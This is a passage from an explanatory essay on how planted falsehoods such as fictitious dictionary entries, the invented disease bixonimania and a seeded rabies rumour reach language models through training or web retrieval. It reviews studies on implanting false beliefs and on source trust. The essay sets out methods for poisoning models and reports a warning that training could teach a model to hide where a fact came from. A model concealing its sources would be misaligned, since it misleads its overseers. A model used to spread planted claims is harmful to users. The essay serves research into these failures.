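Plausibility strongly affected how well training instilled the claims. Before training, the researchers had the original model choose between the true and false versions of each claim. The probability it gave to the false version predicted later success fairly well, accounting for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures (r² near 0.6).

By this standard, many fictitious entries should be easy to implant. No text contradicted Mountweazel's entry until somebody exposed it as fake, and photographers do win grants and publish books, so a model would have learned nothing that conflicted with the entry. Other entries should be harder because they conflict with what a model is likely to have learned. The stone louse supposedly eats rock, and "zzxjoanw" doesn't fit Maori spelling.

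A false claim that is easy to implant may still need more than one appearance. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents, it typically took between 2,000 and 10,000, or about one to five million tokens, to implant the false claims. The Mountweazel entry has fewer than a hundred words, perhaps 130 tokens, so even one million tokens is more than 7,000 times as much text. The documents were also half of the fine-tuning collection, whereas in pretraining the entry would be a few lines among trillions of tokens.

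Those figures may be too high for an entry that contradicts nothing the model already knows, because they come largely from claims that did. FictionalQA suggests that simple recall requires much less, since its models improved on questions about invented events after fewer than five passes through the documents. But those documents described each event several times in different styles, so even one pass gave the models much more exposure than a single entry in one book would.

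The variety of documents also mattered. When all models were trained on 40,000 documents, those trained only on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about the claim as well as those trained on many kinds of document, but were much worse at applying it elsewhere. A model trained on fifty near-identical definitions of "esquivalience" might therefore define the word on request but never use it to describe a colleague who avoids work.

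A plausible falsehood needs less exposure before a model treats it as true, but a single entry provides little exposure. A model is much more likely to treat a plausible entry as true if many sites have copied and reworded it than to accept a better-written fake that appears only in its original dictionary.

### An invented person has few connections

Information about a real person appears in many places. Text about a photographer's teachers, rivals, galleries or reviewers may mention her, for example. Everything about Mountweazel, however, originally came from one paragraph.

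Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found that a model's answers tend to be more stable when such connections are present, although they studied true facts. They began with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so the model's earlier consistency did not reliably predict whether it would keep its answer.

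They then scored each fact by how well the model also knew its neighbours, meaning related facts about the same answer:

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding rates for the m neighbouring questions. In an invented example, a model always names Mountweazel's magazine correctly but gets four related questions right 90%, 80%, 50% and 40% of the time. Its score is 1 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4)^(1/4), or about 0.62. If it never answered one of the four correctly, the score would be zero.

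Among facts that the models always got right at first, pressure from other agents reduced accuracy less on those with high scores. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the top 35% of these facts by score and by 28.8 points on the bottom 35%. For the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering, the drops were 11.3 and 22.6 points.

Misleading context might therefore change a model's answers about Mountweazel more easily than its answers about a real photographer, even if the model recited both biographies equally well. This extends a finding about true facts to false ones, and the finding is only a correlation, so something else about well-connected facts could explain their stability. The answers about Mountweazel might also be harder to change in one way, because Xu and colleagues' misleading context pushed the models towards a plausible wrong answer, and a question about which magazine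 an invented woman worked for has no obvious alternative. Still, the result fits the success of the 40,000 documents, which gave each false claim the connections a short entry lacks by surrounding it with invented researchers, institutions and consequences.

### False facts in the prompt

A false fact can also be given to a model in its input, without changing its weights. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false statements in a labelled part of the system prompt. They counted a model as believing a statement only if it acted on the statement without naming the prompt as its source. The original Qwen3-8B, a small open model, almost never met this standard. When it went along with a statement, it nearly always mentioned where the statement came from. After two objections from the user, it still maintained the false fact in only 0.6%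 of conversations.

The researchers then trained the model on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in the labelled part of the prompt. They tested it on new false facts. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In the test with two objections, a trained version held to the false fact in 47% of conversations.

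They also looked inside the models with a tool that translates internal activity into words. Just after the original model read a false fact, words such as "false" and "wrong" made up an average of 0.53 of the ten most prominent words, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. In the trained model, the averages were 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one, so the training had apparently removed most of the signal that the fact was false. A further round of training penalised the model for mentioning the prompt. The researchers warn that this could teach it to hide the source without believing the fact any more deeply.

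Ordinary chatbots haven't had this special training, so the original model is the better guide to how they might handle a mountweazel pasted into a conversation. It would probably use the entry and attribute it to the pasted text. A made-up fact usually has an advantage when it contradicts nothing the model has learned, but facts dated after the model's cutoff are an exception. When placed in the prompt, they were among the harder facts to pass off as the model's own knowledge, because the model had nothing stored about the event and attributed them to the prompt.

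The same paper found that fine-tuning a model on a false fact can also make it more likely to treat other invented things as real. The test covered 25 models, each fine-tuned on documents about a single false fact. When asked about other invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, they gave the answer "real" an average probability of 0.343, compared with 0.008 for the original model. For real things, the probability hardly changed. A model that accepts a planted name may therefore have become more likely to accept invented names in general, and researchers can detect this only by asking about names they never planted.

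### Training on text marked as false

Most text about famous mountweazels says they are fake, so it matters whether a model learns the warning along with the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting disclaimers at the top of their synthetic documents. One said the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts, and another disclaimer called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

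The disclaimers made the model less likely to treat the egregious claims as true but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. When the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, its answers cited the disclaimer and identified the documents as false, but this ability did not carry over to learning from them. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents looked also made little difference.

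A label did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents. The researchers suggest that the conversations taught the model to play a role without changing its usual answers.

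The training objective could explain why disclaimers have little effect. A warning takes up a sentence or a paragraph, and the model is then trained to predict hundreds of words that assert the claim. The loss doesn't require the model to apply the warning when it later answers a question that doesn't repeat it.

It is less clear whether this happens in ordinary pretraining. One reader commenting on *Negation neglect*, a forum post on models that fail to learn such warnings, imagined a novel in which the singer Ed Sheeran wins an Olympic medal. A model that had memorised the novel might report the medal as real if no one online ever pointed out that it was fictional. Another comment suggested that pretraining may work differently from fine-tuning on synthetic documents, because models firmly accept true events that would have seemed implausible beforehand.

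Articles that expose mountweazels also differ from the disclaimed documents because they are usually mainly about the deception, so the model has to predict many sentences stating that the person or word was invented. An article that recounts Mountweazel's career at length and corrects it only in the last line is closer to the experiment, and it could teach the biography better than the correction. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on plain entries for invented people, another on articles that expose the same entries, and a third on articles that leave the correction to the end. They could then ask each copy whether the people existed.

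## Whether models separate a trusted source from a true claim

The experiment proposed above would vary what the training text reveals about invented people. It could also vary where the entries appear. An encyclopedia surrounds its invented photographer with thousands of real people, and a model that has come to rely on encyclopedias might absorb her more readily than it would from an anonymous forum post. The argument for expecting this runs as follows:

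1. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text.
2. Knowing what reliable sources contain helps to predict other text.
3. A model may therefore learn to absorb more from text that looks reliable.
4. A fictitious entry looks as reliable as the real entries around it.
5. A model should therefore absorb a fictitious entry more than it would absorb the same falsehood from a poor source.

The point about reward follows from the loss, which has no term for truth. The claim about reliable sources is also plausible, since an encyclopedia article on Cleopatra helps to predict exam answers and museum labels, while an anonymous rant about her helps to predict little else. But a text helps with prediction when it agrees with other texts, even if they are all false. Once Dictionary.com carried the fictitious word "esquivalience", for example, knowing the Oxford definition helped to predict that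 site's entry.

Fictitious entries vary in how reliable they look, and the Mountweazel biography is more convincing than "zzxjoanw". Experiments are needed to test whether models absorb more from a text when it is useful.

### Random tags as sources

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested that step directly in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They measured how far a model "internalises" a statement, or treats it as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell a tourist who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome.

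The researchers took 4,000 famous people, wrote six questions about each, and replaced the names with random aliases. Short definitions linked the aliases to the people, for example by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, which represented sources. The tags were random strings of six characters because the model would already have associations with a real name such as Wikipedia.

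The researchers then trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. The first stage mixed definitions with questions and answers, as separate documents. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag always disagreed. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. These were all correct, so the tag was the model's only basis for relying on some more than others.

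After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call the difference "small but significant", and it held over 20 repetitions. They named the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text, though no one had designed it to do so. The model had predicted both kinds of definition equally well during training, so the researchers could not have told from its loss on the definitions that it used one kind more than the other.

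In a variation closer to the case of a mountweazel, the researchers made the tags imperfect, so that the good tag sometimes introduced a false definition and the bad tag sometimes a true one. When the tags were right half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether a definition agreed with the questions and answers in the training data. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model internalised its false definitions more than the bad tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers contradicted the false definitions. A model should internalise a mountweazel more readily if nobody has exposed it, because the training data would not contradict it.

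The effect also depended on word order, showing up reliably only when the definition gave the alias first and ended with the person's name. Dictionary entries use the same order, with the headword before the meaning.

In the second stage, the researchers also used a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this unfamiliar tag than with the reliable one. If it had learned to credit the reliable source and discount the other, its results with the unfamiliar tag should have fallen between those for the other two. The researchers could not explain the discrepancy. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

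The researchers found part of a mechanism. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. For the reliable tag, the push from a definition was more closely aligned with the push from questions about that person, so learning the definition also improved the answers. Why training should produce this alignment is unclear. The researchers also trained probes to identify which tag had introduced the alias from the model's activity while it read a question. The probes failed with the standard word order, so the model probably wasn't retrieving the source as it answered. If pretraining works similarly, a model could absorb an entry more because it came from a dictionary, yet keep no usable record of that source. This would make the claim harder to withdraw once the entry was revealed as fictitious.

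The effect became noticeable at about one billion weights and grew with model size, at least in the small models of the time. The researchers list the toy data as a limitation, and it is a serious one because real pretraining text has many overlapping cues rather than a single tag that cleanly separates true claims from false ones.

### Two invented news outlets

In an older experiment, reported in *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source, each of which matched one of the two outlets' versions. The researchers varied how often these matched the TechNews version, then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did and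 counted how often it gave the TechNews version.

| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model gave the TechNews version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

TechNews was right three times out of four, so a model that reproduced the proportions would have followed it 75% of the time. GPT-3 followed it 92% of the time. The 60% in the last row, where neither outlet deserved preference, shows that the figures are noisy, but the jump from 60% to 92% is large. On this evidence, one fake word among tens of thousands would not make a model trust a dictionary less.

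The test only required the model to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get models to act as the chatbot that the more reliable outlet had described, the early results were inconclusive. The experiment therefore shows a preference for that outlet in recall, but it doesn't show whether the preference extends to the kinds of use that tests of belief depth measure.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as cases in which the model sees a source's claims confirmed and infers that the source is reliable, because that would explain why the claims were true. This interpretation describes the results more than it tests them. Both experiments fine-tuned models that are now long out of date, using a small data set in which the source was the main thing to learn.

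### Professors and institutes in the training text

Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of documents asserting a false claim, and tested whether support from credible people made the models more likely to believe it. They had Claude rewrite the finished documents in four ways. The first version replaced every invented person and institution with a famous and credible one, and the second used believable invented ones. The third removed affiliations and other marks of credibility. The fourth kept the people but put all the technical language into lay terms.

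The three versions that changed only people and institutions worked equally well. Lay wording lowered belief on some tests, especially one that gave the model highly technical descriptions. But the rewriting also made those documents more generic, so the researchers could not tell which change was responsible.

A separate experiment started with documents that contradicted details of the false claim, supported it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and making the support more direct each helped a good deal. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

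This counts against the idea that a model absorbs text according to how reputable it looks, but differences between the two experiments could explain why their results disagree. In the experiment with tags, the model first saw evidence about which tag was reliable. Slocum and colleagues supplied no such evidence, and all of their documents supported the same claim, so the model had no conflicting claims to choose between. They also used 20 million tokens for each claim, and that volume may have outweighed everything else. Finally, a professor who appears in an article is a different cue from the publication that printed it, just as the mention of government grants in Mountweazel's entry is a different cue from the entry's source, the *New Columbia Encyclopedia*.

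Neither experiment tested a claim that appears once, in a reliable source, among ordinary pretraining text. For a claim printed only once, the laboratory evidence supports a bias towards sources that have proved right, but does not show how large that bias is.

### Popularity and reliability

There is much more evidence on claims that a model reads in its prompt. This evidence is relevant to retrieval, where the prompt can include the source's name.

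The largest test is Learn2Discern, which Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) describe in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models. In each trial they asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a particular news site gave a certain figure, and asked for its answer again. They made this figure by multiplying the true one by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites ranged from obscure to famous and from unreliable to reliable. The researchers paired sites with figures independently, so a reliable site was as likely as an unreliable one to be wrong.

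Let P₁ be the model's first answer, P₂ its second, T the truth and C the site's claim. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the change, |P₁ − P₂|, and the site's reliability. It would be 1 if larger changes always went with better sites, and 0 if the two had nothing to do with each other. Truth discernment is the correlation between the size of the change and

improvement = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

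which is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer. Suppose that the truth is 100 and a model first answers 80. A claim of 200 has an improvement of 20 − 100 = −80, so the model should leave it alone.

Overall, the correlations with reliability (0.03) and popularity (0.07) were both very weak. When two sites of different reliability made the same claim, each model changed its answer more for the more reliable site only 51 or 52% of the time.

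Newer and larger models did better at telling good claims from bad ones. Truth discernment ran from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Source discernment did not improve in the same way, and GPT-5 scored 0.032, lower than the older GPT-4o at 0.06. GPT-5 was the newest model in the test, so the models of December 2026 may not have the same weakness.

A model may score low because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them fairly well but fails to use the judgement. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the professional ratings. With this prompt, the size of the change in the models' answers had a correlation of 0.089 with the professional ratings and 0.46 with the models' own. The models therefore misjudged many sites,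 and even by their own ratings they often changed their answers too much for a bad site or too little for a good one.

The models were told what the sites had claimed only by a user, who might have been lying, and this could have affected the results. The researchers repeated the test on two smaller models, either telling them that a web search had confirmed the attribution or showing them the claim as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar. However, the study covers only numbers and news sites, and the results may be different for reference works.

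Better source discernment would make a chatbot more vulnerable to mountweazels. A model that weighed sources perfectly would be more inclined to accept "esquivalience" from the *New Oxford American Dictionary* than from a forum. Truth discernment doesn't help much either, since it relies on comparing a claim with what the model already knows, and a good fake doesn't contradict any of that knowledge.

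### When a name tips the balance

Other experiments have found strong effects of source labels, which looks like a contradiction. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The models had to pick one. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer without sources, then with them, and took the difference:

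source preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

The sources were invented too. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations.

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of articles with the same content but the names of different real outlets or journals attached, and asked which was better. Several models strongly preferred certain sources, and telling them to disregard the source did little to change this. Some preferences were sensible. Models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Other cases look more like a failure to recognise the name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's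 fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on X.

These results and those of Ashkinaze and colleagues can all be right, because the tasks differ. A source's name can determine which of two claims a model chooses when the model has nothing else to go on. The name seems to have much less influence on how far a model moves from its own answer. A question about a mountweazel doesn't closely resemble either task, since the model has no answer of its own and usually sees only one claim.

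Repetition overrides models' preference for official sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice, with the same user's name on both copies, all 13 models switched to preferring that user's version over the government's. Repetition shifted the preference by about 30 percentage points on average, while naming two different users at the head of a single table shifted it by only about 6. Seeing the text again mattered far more than how many people were behind it. If a search returns a dictionary's trap word along with two websites that copied it, the copies may therefore persuade a model even when all three clearly come from one entry.

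In models that read images of pages, the outlet's name has an even larger effect. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) put different mastheads on the same news article and measured how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" when asked whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source. The *New York Times* scored highest of the eight outlets and the *National Enquirer* lowest. In the main model, the masthead outweighed the evidence in the article by about 1.8 to 1. But the test almost guaranteed this effect, because the question was about the source and a model that answered from the masthead was doing roughly what it had been asked. A more useful result is that, across seven models, the outlet's name, logo or web address could override the article's content, while a named author, an appeal to authority in the text and the page layout could not. That fits what Slocum and colleagues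 found about professors and institutes in training documents.

### Scholarly style

A fictitious entry seems authoritative partly because it shares the style of the real entries around it. Two older studies disagree about how much style influences a model.

In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) wrote false statements such as "water itself is highly toxic" into tweets, blog posts, news reports and research papers. They put one of these texts in the prompt and asked questions related to its false statement. All three models they tested, including ChatGPT, gave fewer correct answers as the style became more scholarly, and the fewest with research papers. The researchers report a perfect correlation, but with only four styles, that is weaker evidence than it sounds. The styles probably also differed in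 how much supporting detail they gave for the falsehood.

The same paper also compares putting false texts in the prompt with training on them, using a small model called Alpaca. Alpaca answered 81% of the questions correctly at first. Its accuracy fell to 39% with one false text in the prompt, but only to 57% or 68%, depending on the method, after fine-tuning on 1,846 such texts. A fictitious entry that a search tool fetches may therefore affect an answer more than the same entry in the training data.

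Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found that a web page's relevance to a question influenced models' answers more than its style did. They gathered real web pages on both sides of disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave models one page from each side. Adding scientific references to a page, or making its tone more neutral, had little effect on how often models sided with it and sometimes made them do so less often. Models sided with a page noticeably more often when the researchers added only a line at the top saying it was about the question.

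Bian and colleagues tested one false text against what the model already knew, while Wan and colleagues gave the model two conflicting texts and told it to use nothing else. Neither study used reference works. But if relevance is what counts, dictionary entries have a large advantage regardless of their reputation. An entry that begins with "esquivalience" and then defines it is directly relevant to the question "What does esquivalience mean?"

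### A source with no rival

Most fictitious entries don't conflict with any other source. Before 2005 nobody had published a different meaning for "esquivalience", so a model would not have had to choose between sources. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) compared this situation with one in which sources conflict. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan and a fan-fiction site, and as unsigned conspiratorial rants. Each document had a matching web address.

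Models did fairly well at choosing the better source when a trustworthy document and an untrustworthy one disagreed on a figure, such as an agency's budget. Models that reason before answering did best. In another task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, and the prompt included instructions to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy and to answer "I don't know" without reliable information. Every model still repeated the untrustworthy document's figure more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always, yet all of them could correctly identify the better sources when asked.

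These were models from the first half of 2025, and later ones may hold back more. Still, the result means that a model repeating a mountweazel as fact doesn't by itself show that it trusts the source. Suppose a researcher pastes the Mountweazel biography into a prompt with its encyclopedia's name, and the model repeats it as fact. The model might have done the same if the prompt had attributed the biography to a fan-fiction site.

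### Records of being right

Encyclopedias earn trust through entries that readers can check, and readers extend that trust to entries they can't. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, November 2026) tested whether six models do the same. The prompt described a village where two people forecast the river's level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then backed explanations of other local events, for which the prompt gave no right answer. For a recurring fever, for instance, the possible explanations were conditions in the goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground.

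Five of the six models gave a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credence on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster backed it. For spiritual explanations, the difference was under 6 points. Low initial credence in spiritual explanations doesn't fully explain this. When Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits, that initial credence was much higher, but in four of those five models the better forecaster's backing still made more difference for natural explanations. The models also trusted a good forecaster less about natural causes when he credited his success to a river spirit.

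In another part of the study, models rated meaningless statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used New Age language, the models generally rated the spiritual leader at least as credible as the scientist, although people in the original experiment had favoured the scientist. After Guan reworded the statements in physics vocabulary, most models rated the scientist more credible.

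So when a source's record is given in the prompt, the credit a model gives its claim depends on whether the claim seems to belong to the source's field. Mountweazels generally seem to belong, and an invented word in a dictionary should get full credit because dictionaries built their record on defining words. The stone louse is more doubtful because it is a zoological joke in a medical dictionary, though its Latin name helps it fit. These are guesses from a study of forecasters and spirits that gave the record in the prompt. A model would have to learn a dictionary's record from training.

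### What a fictitious entry can isolate

Deliberately fictitious entries are better than ordinary errors for testing whether a model separates a trusted source from a true claim, because the claim is false but the source is as reliable as usual. Editors write a planted entry with their usual care over form, and they know that it is false and when it first appeared. A common misconception appears in good and bad sources alike, so a model that repeats it could have learned it from any of them. A slip such as "dord" starts in one place, but errors of that kind tend to occur where the editors were careless or the subject is hard, and a model might pick up on signs of either.

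*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from November, calls for tests that separate a source's authority from how persuasively its claim is written. One way to do this is to vary dates and provenance while leaving the possible answers alone. A fictitious entry gives such a test one of the conditions it needs, and the others have to come from the researchers. Here is how the results might look, with invented figures for how often a model accepts a definition after reading it:

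| Where the definition appears | Rare real word | Invented word |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary page | 80% | 78% |
| Fan-fiction site | 45% | 43% |

This model relies heavily on the source, which makes a difference of 35 points, and can barely tell invented words from real ones. If the bottom row had been 79% and 77%, the source would have made almost no difference, and the model would be accepting whatever it read. A historical mountweazel can supply only the top right-hand figure, which is the same in both cases.

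Even the full table can't show that accepting the invented word was a mistake. Someone who looked up "esquivalience" in 2001 had good reason to believe the dictionary and no reason to doubt it, and the same is true of a model that repeats the definition in that position. A model makes a mistake when it follows the source despite evidence against the entry, as Pythia did when the good tag was right 95% of the time.

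A better test, which none of the experiments above tried, would tell the model that one word on a dictionary page is fictitious and then ask about that word and the words around it. A model that can separate trust in a source from the truth of a claim should reject that word and still accept the rest. Rejecting the whole page would be an overreaction, since McKean's confession about one word was no reason to doubt the thousands of others.

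## Made-up facts that chatbots find on the web

In most tests of source labels, researchers put the false text into the prompt, but a chatbot that searches the web can find an invented fact on its own. The best-known recent case is bixonimania, an eye disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up in early 2024. No reference work printed it, so it is a planted fact rather than a fictitious entry.

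### Two blog posts and two preprints

Osmanovic Thunström was teaching students, mostly in medicine and psychology, how developers build language models. She wanted an example that would let them trace a word from its first appearance to a chatbot's answer. She explained in a Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that models learn mostly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's collection of web pages that goes back to 2007. She invented a university, expecting universities to rank highly as sources, and a researcher who worked there. She also put the word on blogs so it would appear in several places.

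According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that hasn't been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), the first of the papers, describes a rare condition that turns the eyelids pink and affects about one person in 90,000. It reports that a program can detect the condition from photographs with 92% accuracy and calls this "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The acknowledgments thank a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise.

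The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and describes its method as an "r-BS design". A specialist would also notice subtler signs. Both papers define blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The second sorts patients into Fitzpatrick skin types as far as Z, though the real scale runs from I to VI. And "mania" is a psychiatric term, so no eye disease would have that name.

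Chatbots soon repeated the invention. Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some answers were responses to direct questions about the disease, and others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

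The chatbot needed some steering to name bixonimania from symptoms alone. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. She ruled those out, then mentioned long hours at a screen and an interest in blue-light glasses. The chatbot suggested several more conditions, including hyperpigmentation, before bixonimania.

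Researchers repeated it as well. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes and published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* in a peer-reviewed journal in November 2024. QOSHE's *A researcher published a paper on a made-up disease* (2026), a repost of an Upworthy article, quotes the sentence in which they call bixonimania "an emerging form" of this darkening. The journal later retracted the paper.

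Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she doesn't compare chatbots' answers before and after the citation. The citation also can't explain answers that chatbots gave seven months earlier.

### What the chatbots could have read in April

No chatbot could have found the bixonimania papers on the server before 26 April, though many accounts of the case suggest that chatbots read a paper full of jokes, such as the Starfleet Academy, and missed them all. The server's record shows that *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* went online that day at 10:49 in the morning, Swedish time. The second paper followed on 6 May. Any answer from before 26 April must have drawn on the blog posts, if it drew on anything. The first post went up on 16 March, and the first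 paper's reference list cites a Medium page as accessed on 30 March.

Even after 26 April, a chatbot may not have received the jokes, because search tools often pass a model only an extract of each page. The first paper's abstract contains no admission that anything is invented. The word "fictional" first appears in the section on data collection, and "made up" first appears in the results. A model or a dermatologist with only the title and abstract would have had little besides the wrong wavelengths to suggest that the paper was fake.

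Osmanovic Thunström mostly describes the case as one about training data, though she also mentions that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, calls the false answers "a direct consequence of their training data and response generation processes". It offers no evidence for this, and the passage is labelled as AI-generated.

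Timing makes training an unlikely explanation for the April answers. Developers normally take months to collect and filter text, train a model on it and test the result before release, and here they would have had about six weeks at most. Even if the posts had got into a training run in time, the OLMo experiments suggest that two blog posts among trillions of tokens would have had little effect on the model. A search engine, by contrast, can list a new page within days or even hours. Retrieval also explains why so little text was enough. Nobody else used the word, so a search for it could return only the inventor's pages, and models commonly repeat a lone source even when it is a poor one.

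Some answers may not have depended on the posts at all. Copilot's remark that bixonimania is intriguing and relatively rare would fit any invented disease, and Jung and Gonen found that models often define terms that don't exist. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that the posts had an influence, because nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light, but only if the user hadn't mentioned it first.

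The strongest evidence would be a chatbot giving the name "bixonimania" when told only the symptoms, since no model would produce that word by luck. This would count only if the word had not appeared earlier in the conversation or in anything the chatbot had saved from previous ones.

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, reports that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, told a user that 90,000 people worldwide had the disorder. The number could be a garbled copy of the rate in the first paper, one in 90,000. It could also be correctly calculated from that rate, because one in 90,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people is 90,000 people. Or it may come from the first blog post, which was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?" In each case, text about the disease almost certainly reached the model, though the number doesn't show how.

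The article's headline is less careful. It claims that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but nothing in the article supports this.

### The missing control disease

The project apparently had no control disease, meaning a second invented disease that the team left unpublished. A researcher could add one by inventing two equally believable diseases, publishing one chosen by coin toss, and asking chatbots about both in the same words. Suppose a chatbot explains the published disease in 17 of 20 fresh conversations and the unpublished one in 6 of 20. Publishing the pages would then have raised the count by 11.

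This comparison matters most for direct questions. When a user only describes symptoms, a chatbot would almost never mention the unpublished name, so a few clear cases of it mentioning the published one would be convincing without a control.

Nobody can tell from the published answers whether a model overlooked the jokes or never received them. To test whether the jokes mattered, the team could have published a similar paper on another invented disease, without jokes such as the mention of Starfleet Academy. If chatbots had repeated both diseases equally often, the jokes would have made no difference, and the researchers could then have checked whether the search tool had passed them to the model.

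### DuckDuckGo and the rabies rumour

In June 2026, an AI-generated answer on the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance, who had also died of it. Dellinger (2026) reported in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* that members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai write falsehoods in the hope that AI models will absorb them, and that Vance's death from rabies was one of their favourites. He blames the answer partly on this campaign and partly on the AI system, which combined its sources badly and made up connections between them.

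So a single answer can mix a planted claim with one the system made up. Dellinger mentions a running joke about Vance but none about Trump, so the system may have added the claim that the president had died. Anyone tracing such an answer has to look for a source for each claim.

The rumour also differs from bixonimania because it was about two of the most written-about people in the world. Despite all that coverage, a search that pairs the vice president's name with rabies may return mainly pages by the people who made up the story, because newspapers don't normally report that he does not have the disease. The model's stored knowledge is little help, since training that ended in 2025 can't establish who was alive in June 2026.

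Retrieval is the more likely route here too, though the published facts don't prove it. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. If the claim came from training, one of those companies must have collected the forum's posts before training the model that produced the answer. Dellinger lists the models but doesn't say which one that was or when the posts were written.

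### Telling retrieval from training

Five checks help to separate the two routes, and each has a weakness.

| Check | What it can show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with search switched off | If the claim disappears, the answer probably depended on retrieval | Telling a chatbot not to search may not disable its search tool |
| Compare the publication date with the training cutoff | A model can't have learned a claim that nobody had published before its training ended | Developers sometimes train a model further after the stated cutoff |
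| Read the server logs | A visit just after the question suggests that the system fetched the page | The search system may use a stored copy and make no visit |
| Open the links in the answer | A link to a page with the claim suggests that the search found it | The linked page may not contain the claim, or the model may have known it already |
| Remove the page and ask again later | If the claim disappears within days, the answer probably came from that page | Copies may survive, and the search index may be out of date |

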